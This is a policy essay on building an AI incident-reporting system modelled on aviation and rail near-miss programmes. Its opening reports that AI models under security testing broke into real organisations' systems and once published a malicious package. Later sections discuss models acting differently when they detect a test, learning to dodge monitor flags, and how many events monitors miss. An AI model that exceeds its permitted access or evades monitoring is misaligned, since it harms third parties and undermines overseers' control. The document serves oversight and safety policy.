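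Several other discoveries followed from this one. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. The company connected the two events the next day and made its role public on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own tests and quickly found three break-ins, described in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic told Irregular, which had run the tests, on 27 July. A few days later, Irregular alerted Google to similar events in May, probably as a result of the same inquiry. OpenAI's wider search found the Medicare case.

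If Hugging Face had missed the July break-in, the other events might have stayed hidden much longer, even though the developers already had the logs. These discoveries were not independent, so nobody can use the overlap between them to estimate how many similar events remain unknown.

Victims often did not notice these events. Hugging Face did, but the Australian government did not, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Nobody connected the package with an AI test until Anthropic read its own logs.

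Nearly all the cases involving developers' own agents arose in testing, but this is weak evidence that released systems are safer. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its tests, which is plausible but is the company's own judgement. Developers also chose to search their tests, where they can read every transcript without intruding on customers, and have published no comparable search of what customers' agents did.

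### How long disclosure takes

Developers may notice an event without disclosing it, so a lack of disclosures does not show that nothing happened. Google confirmed its May case on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it (Anews, 2026, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*). Until then, it had been one of the few leading developers that had not disclosed a lapse of this kind (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

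Google argued that the break-ins did not need to be disclosed because they caused no harm and the model had stopped each time it realised the systems were real. Jack Cable, a security company's chief executive and one of the Transluce researchers, replied that models were going beyond their bounds and carrying out real attacks. Cable's argument is stronger if the aim is to learn from such events. By Google's standard, the United crew's early descent towards Dulles in 1974 would not have needed reporting either, since the aircraft landed safely.

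Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI agents, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The true median is probably higher, because the ledger includes only disclosed incidents. For example, if another 20 incidents from the same period are still secret and will all take longer to emerge than any in the ledger, the median for all 79 would be the 40th-shortest delay instead of the 30th.

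OpenAI is still making disclosures. By 25 September it had notified dozens of organisations whose websites its models might have affected, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. It generally withholds their names when needed to protect them. The company expects its review to take months, and chief executive Sam Altman said it was prioritising the most severe cases, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*.

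The disclosures also leave out details that others would need. Only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's ledger came with the exact model and version, and 24% with a full account of the root cause. A hospital or bank that uses AI agents could not tell from most of these reports whether it was running the same model.

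## Which features of aviation's system could carry over to AI deployment?

News reports are the main source of information about AI failures, and journalists usually hear of a failure only after it has hurt somebody. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) proposed that people who build and use AI systems report near misses voluntarily, in confidence and without punishment, as pilots do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues for reporting harmful AI events, partly because it may cost companies and government less than other proposed rules.

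*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares nine American industries. Wei and Heim consider NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the best voluntary system but doubt that it suits AI. AI developers compete hard and share few technical details. Unions help run airlines' own reporting programmes, but AI developers' staff have almost none. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in any industry. Wei and Heim also worry that an AI regulator that cooperated with developers as closely as the FAA does with airlines would end up serving the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture.

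### Copies of NASA's system in other industries

The United States has been trying to copy ASRS for its railways since 2007. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, made its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) permanent in 2014. NASA receives the reports, removes the names and passes them to a team from the railway, the unions and the FRA. The railway may not discipline an employee who reports unless somebody was hurt, hazardous material escaped or the employee broke the law on purpose.

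Few railways joined. According to *Federal Railroad Administration* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, 23 of nearly 800 were taking part in August 2022. After a toxic derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the six largest freight railways all promised to join. Kelley (2025) reported for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism that two had begun trials by August 2025, but no large freight railway had ever stayed beyond a trial. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had also closed the group negotiating terms because its talks were deadlocked. A year later, the FRA's *Participating Railroads* listed 21 participants. Norfolk Southern was listed only as a trial participant, and BNSF, the other company that had begun a trial, was not listed.

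The large railways called the system slow, said their internal programmes worked better, and feared that repeat offenders would exploit it. A union representative told Kelley that the railways had never presented evidence of abuse. Even so, unions had accepted a limit of two protected reports per employee for certain types of event.

The complaint about speed is stronger. An airline with its own programme gets the report directly from its employee and can forward a copy to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue collecting reports, forecasts up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with 107,100 (85%) arriving through airlines. All of the 4,000 expected rail reports would come straight from employees, so a railway has to wait for NASA to process them. NASA's aviation and rail programmes each cost about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per aviation report and $750 per rail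 report.

C3RS may well have made its members safer. An FRA analysis found that accidents per million train miles fell by about 20% at participating railways and by 3% at the others. But railways that volunteer for it are probably working on safety in other ways too, so the comparison cannot show how much the reports contributed.

Trust took longer to build than the large railways allowed. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) followed a trial at three terminals of one large freight railway. The company planned a 12-month trial, while the FRA's first demonstration had lasted five years. Employees doubted that the programme would protect them, and the company had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. Lessons also stayed at individual terminals. One terminal's team replaced some outdated terminology but did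 not recommend the change to other terminals, although it thought they probably used the same terms. United made a similar mistake in 1974 when it warned only its own pilots.

Trust can also break down after a company has joined. In 2016 the unions at Amtrak, the national passenger railway, temporarily left C3RS during a contract dispute, after the company had introduced a zero-tolerance safety policy. That April an Amtrak train hit a backhoe near Chester, Pennsylvania, and killed two workers. The NTSB found more than two dozen unsafe conditions and concluded that an effective reporting programme would have made Amtrak's managers aware of the danger.

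A bill introduced in February 2026 would require the largest railways and Amtrak to take part for two years, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*. The requirement would address the companies' reluctance, but two years may be too short to win over their employees.

In health care, NASA agreed in 2000 to build a similar system for hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. NASA's 2025 request lists only the aviation and rail systems, so the hospital system has probably closed. Cybersecurity has relied more on legal duties to report incidents. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 such requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine.

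The copies of the American reporting system that have lasted best are in aviation. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021), reports that 12 other countries have similar schemes. Pilots in those countries also hold licences that a regulator can suspend, and they fly the same types of aircraft, so the American design probably needed little adjustment.

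### Seven features and what they depend on

The table lists the condition that makes each feature work in aviation and a possible substitute where AI does not meet it.

| Feature | Condition in aviation | Does AI meet it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recording of ordinary use | Airliners carry recorders, and the data describe a machine | Partly. Developers can log the models they host, but the logs contain private conversations | Logs of an agent's actions, with conversations opened only when needed |
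| Event definitions with denominators | Aircraft have known limits, and a flight is an obvious unit to count | Rarely. The right behaviour depends on the request | Rules about permissions, and rates per session and per action |
| Protection for people who report | The regulator can waive a penalty that pilots fear | No. AI engineers need no licence | A ban on punishing honest mistakes that staff report |
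| Receiver without enforcement power | NASA has expert staff, and the FAA pays | Not yet | A public body outside the regulator, with a link to investigators |
| Gatekeeper for identity | Pilots choose someone they trust | Not for users, who have no association | An independent person who needs the user's consent |
| Pooling among competitors | Airlines share aircraft types, airports and a regulator | Partly. Developers face similar hazards but guard their methods | A pool limited to events and rates, or one run by customers |
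| Short mandatory list | People can recognise the events | Partly. Current laws mostly wait for serious harm | A few recognisable actions, reportable even if harmless |

### Recording ordinary use

A flight recorder stores speeds and heights, which reveal little about anyone except the crew, but an AI log may contain details of a user's illness, marriage or trade secrets. Removing names protects users only partly, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from disguised or combined data (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

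Developers can reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by recording an agent's actions separately from its conversations. A coding agent's action log would list the files it changed, the programs it ran, the computers it contacted and the permissions it had. Software could search this log routinely, and a reviewer would read the conversation only if the software flagged something. A chatbot that only talks takes no actions to log, so a person or software has to read the conversation.

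Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer without having to keep a log. Aviation has a similar gap because most light aircraft have no flight data programme. NASA partly fills it by collecting voluntary reports from private pilots. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could keep logs, much as an airline does for aircraft that another company built.

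Outside researchers can find faults in open-weight models without seeing any user's session. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them in good faith, and a way of passing each report to everyone affected. A flaw report can show that a model will give dangerous instructions when asked in a certain way, but not how often users ask.

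Even a complete log of what an AI system did may end before any harm occurs. By the time a flight lands, the airline usually knows whether anyone was hurt. But an AI agent may write code with a security hole that nobody exploits for a year, or a chatbot may suggest a wrong dose that the user takes the next day. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies running the system may not see such later effects.

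Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered faults in running services, so the share for harmful advice could be quite different. With customers' agreement, a developer could check a random sample of a coding agent's work six months later to see whether engineers had needed to repair it. For medical advice, the developer would have no similar record to check unless users agreed to answer questions later.

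Recording ordinary use has one advantage over testing, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, just as a crew may fly more carefully with an observer in the cockpit. Airlines reduce this problem by recording every flight in the same way, and a developer can do the same if nothing in the session reveals the monitoring. The advantage disappears if the developer trains the model to trigger fewer flags, because the model may learn to avoid the flags and keep the behaviour. The developer could check for this by comparing the monitor's results with those of a second monitor that it never uses in training.

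### Deciding what counts as an event

A descent of more than 1,000 feet a minute close to the ground is suspicious on nearly any approach. Few actions by an AI system are suspicious across so many settings. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, his paper on the AI Incident Database, McGregor (2020) noted that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can apply intelligent systems anywhere. An agent that deletes 300 files has done its job if the user asked it to clear out old copies, but not if the user asked it to correct a spelling mistake.

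Definitions based on permission avoid some of this difficulty. An agent's software could flag a session if the agent used a password that nobody had given it, contacted a computer outside an approved list, deleted files outside its working folder, or switched off a log. Software can compare each of these recorded actions with a limit set in advance, as it does for an exceedance. The remaining problems are similar to those airlines face. For example, a badly drawn list of approved computers would cause false alarms, as the standard descent limit does at an airport with a steep approach.

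Event counts also need a denominator. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw counts cannot distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one, and recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. Airlines can measure exposure by counting flights, but AI sessions are a less consistent unit because they can last ten seconds or ten hours.

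Suppose a coding agent causes 1,000 confirmed events in 2 million sessions one month, and 1,300 in 3 million the next. The rate falls from 5 to 4.3 per 10,000 sessions. But if the average session also shrinks from 20 actions to 10 as customers start using the agent for smaller jobs, the rate per 10,000 actions rises from 0.25 to 0.43, an increase of 73%. A developer that published only one of these rates could choose the one that made its agent look safer.

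Another question, which Sidhu and colleagues list as unresolved, is how to count repeated failures. If an update makes a model delete the wrong folder in 500 sessions on the same day, a database could record one incident or 500. A safety office needs both figures, the 500 to know how many users were exposed and the single entry to know that one repair should be enough.

### How many events does a monitor miss?

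In this invented example, a developer records 2 million sessions of a coding agent in a month. Its monitor flags 4,000 sessions, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of them contain a real event, so the other 3,000 are false alarms. To find out what the monitor missed, the developer has reviewers read 10,000 sessions chosen at random from the 1,996,000 it did not flag, and they find two events.

Two events in 10,000 sessions imply about 400 in all the unflagged sessions (2 ÷ 10,000 × 1,996,000 = 399). The month's total would then be about 1,400 events, of which the monitor would have detected 71% (1,000 ÷ 1,399).

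This method does not require the channels to be independent, as comparing two lists of events does. Reviewers read a random sample of sessions, so an event that is hard for the monitor to detect is as likely to be in the sample as any other. The weakness is that reviewers find very few events. The table shows the usual 95% Poisson range for a count of two.

| | Average number of events per 10,000 unflagged sessions | Missed events | Detection rate |
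|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.24 | About 50 | 95% |
| Estimate | 2 | About 400 | 71% |
| Upper end | 7.2 | About 1,440 | 41% |

If samples of this size contained 7.2 events on average, about one in 40 would still contain two or fewer. The developer therefore cannot tell whether its monitor catches nearly everything or less than half. Even if the sample contained no events, the monitor could have missed about 600.

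A larger sample narrows the range but takes longer to review. If reviewers read 100,000 unflagged sessions and found 20 events, the range would shrink to between 62% and 80%. At ten minutes a session, 10,000 sessions take about 1,670 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, so 100,000 would take ten people a year. The 4,000 flagged sessions take about 670 hours.

The developer might try to save time by concentrating on sessions that the monitor found slightly suspicious. Reviewers would find more missed events this way, but they would check few of the sessions the monitor considered harmless, which is where any events it cannot recognize would be. If reviewers read 2,000 of 1.9 million sessions rated harmless and found no events, the 1.9 million could still contain about 2,800.

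Reviewers' mistakes also change the estimate. If one of the two events in the random sample was a false alarm, the estimate rises from 71% to 83%. If reviewers grew tired of reading harmless sessions and missed two more events, it instead falls to 56%. A second reviewer should read every event found in the sample, and a manager could mix known events into the sessions, without telling the reviewers, to see how many they notice.

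Developers can also plant known events in the monitor's input. This takes much less work than reading 10,000 sessions, but it measures only how well the monitor finds failures someone has already imagined.

### Who can report, and what should protect them?

Pilots have a personal reason to fix hazards because they would be on board in a crash. They can also report what they saw and what they misunderstood. An AI model does not face the danger its user does, and its explanation of what it did is more output that may be wrong.

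*Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes tools that would let agents file incident reports, with filters to keep out large numbers of worthless ones. Such a report could be a useful lead. If an agent reports that it has reached a computer outside its task, a reviewer knows which part of the log to read. The reviewer should then use the log, not the agent's account, to establish what happened.

The best human witnesses are users, staff who review flagged sessions, and engineers who set up the system. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who misreads a chart. The FAA can encourage the pilot to report the mistake by waiving a licence suspension, but that incentive wouldn't work for the engineer, who has no licence and may instead fear dismissal or a claim for breach of confidentiality.

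California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to some employees who report serious risks, but ASRS is not a whistleblowing system, according to Hooey's presentation. A whistleblower law stops an employer from punishing someone for speaking up, but it may still let the employer punish that person for their own mistakes that they report. AI developers could close this gap themselves by promising in writing not to discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, with exceptions for deliberate and reckless acts.

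Protection for companies is more controversial. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Chatzipanagiotis argues that the EU's AI Act would work better if it separated reporting from liability and set up independent investigators, as aviation has done. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

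In support, Wei and Heim cite a survey of health-care workers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports. Fear of litigation can also lead companies to keep fewer records, which would damage any system that relies on logs. But a company could use a report to escape responsibility for harm it caused. Wei and Heim note that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies to account, because the two goals call for opposite designs, and they suggest a separate system for each.

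*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that EU aviation law already combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter. That is a good argument for protecting individual engineers, but the same law still requires the airline to correct the problem. For companies, the closer precedent is the FAA's flight data programme, which protects an airline's data only as long as the airline acts on dangerous trends. Similar conditional protection for AI companies could stop regulators from using near-miss reports as evidence, while still letting injured people sue and use the company's ordinary logs.

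### Where should the reports go?

A regulator can frighten off people who might report. Wei and Heim point out that it may also prefer not to receive reports that make its own work look bad. Managers at Reagan National's control tower reportedly discouraged reports for a similar reason.

No public body does for AI what NASA does for aviation, but several proposals would create one. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asks Congress to set up a voluntary national reporting hub. Bills in Congress have proposed voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting like that in health care and transport, because many risks appear only after a system is released.

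Each of NASA's systems costs $3 million a year, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Expertise may be harder to find. NASA can draw on experienced pilots, but many of the people who best understand a leading AI model work for its developer. A new body would have to hire some of them and stop them from handling reports about a former employer.

A body that receives reports but has no power also cannot make anyone act on them, as the controller who wanted the airspace near Teterboro redesigned found. Dixon and Frase (2024) of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommend adding a safety board to investigate significant AI incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, observe that AI incident databases lack the specialist investigators that aviation has. A board like the NTSB could find causes and publish them, but the Washington collision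 followed years of unheeded warnings, which suggests that developers should also have to respond to the board's recommendations by a deadline.

The receiver would have to decide how much detail to keep. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends protecting privacy by replacing free text with categories broad enough that many reports fall into each. By contrast, Hooey quotes Charles Billings, who helped create ASRS, as saying that the value of reports lies in studying the narratives, not in counting events. The receiver could accommodate both views by letting its analysts read the full account and showing only categories and an edited summary in the public database. A system with categories alone would have lost the Monterey pilot's explanation that nobody answered the radio.

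### A gatekeeper for users

At an airline, pilots choose the gatekeeper, and there are few enough pilots for that person to know many of them. A developer could set up the same arrangement for its engineers. Its users, however, are strangers with no association to represent them, and most would be alarmed if an employee called them about a private conversation.

A business that supplies the model to its own staff or customers could provide a gatekeeper. A hospital, for example, already knows which doctor used the system and has rules about confidentiality. For the public, an independent person could hold the key that links sessions to accounts. The gatekeeper would message the user through the product to ask if they would explain what happened, and the developer would learn the user's name only with the user's permission. As in aviation, the rules would need exceptions for serious danger,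 and users should know them in advance.

Choosing a time limit for keeping logs is difficult. Under the FAA's model plan, an airline permanently removes crew identities after about a week. AI developers found several of the 2026 break-ins by reading test logs that were weeks or months old. If they deleted customers' logs after a week, a similar search of those logs would not find break-ins that old. Developers could delete conversations early and keep logs of agents' actions longer, which would preserve a record of an agent's break-in but not of a chatbot's bad advice.

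### Pooling among competitors

Airlines compete for passengers, but they fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a report of one airline's near miss is useful to the others. AI developers also share hazards, such as agents leaving a badly isolated test environment. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all disclosed versions of that failure in 2026.

Reports from different kinds of organisation can add a great deal. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Bird strikes are unusually easy to detect and report because they often leave a mark on the aircraft and nobody is to blame. Reports from different organisations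 could also help in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the victim could see the attack but not which company's model was behind it.

Trade secrets are the main obstacle to pooling. Developers may fear that a full report will reveal how they train their models. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites verification under the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where such concerns can lead to under-reporting. Wei and Heim add that companies need to know how competition law treats the exchange of safety information.

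A narrower pool would avoid much of this. Developers could share event definitions, rates, and descriptions of how an agent got past a control, without sharing training data or model designs. They would also have to publish their detection rates, because otherwise the developer with the best monitor would appear to have the most dangerous model. Customers could also form their own pool. Ten hospitals using models from four developers, for example, would have no reason to hide failures from one another, and together they would notice a fault that each had seen only once.

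### A short list with a duty to look

The large railways' refusal to join C3RS shows why a voluntary system needs some compulsory reports beside it. People disagree about how many to require. Sidhu and colleagues contrast the AI Act, whose reporting duty covers only serious harm, with proposals to require reports of every incident and near miss. A broad duty would reveal problems that look minor one at a time, but it could overwhelm the authority reading the reports.

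A duty to report only incidents that cause harm would miss most of the evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also show how companies exploit loose wording in reporting laws. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their data breach reporting laws, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

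A short list for AI could name actions that somebody can recognise without estimating harm:

- An AI system enters a computer system that its operator had no permission to use.
- It disables or evades a safeguard, a monitor or a log.
- A developer discovers that its monitoring was not working while a model was in use.
- Someone outside the company obtains an unreleased model.

The Medicare break-in would have qualified under the first entry, even though it injured nobody. Developers could report minor events as a monthly total and file separate reports only for serious ones, so the hypothetical developer would not have to file 1,000 forms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly recommends asking for more documentation as severity rises. It also supports open reporting because regulators do not have to specify the harms in advance. A voluntary channel would therefore still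 be needed for hazards that nobody had thought to list.

Even a well-written list of events achieves little if companies do not look for them. International aviation standards also require airlines to monitor flight data. The EU already requires providers of high-risk AI systems and of the most capable general-purpose models to monitor them after release, but Sidhu and colleagues found no standard method for doing so. Regulators could require developers of widely used agents to check a random sample of unflagged sessions and publish the sample size and the number of events found. Outsiders could then estimate how much the monitor might be missing.
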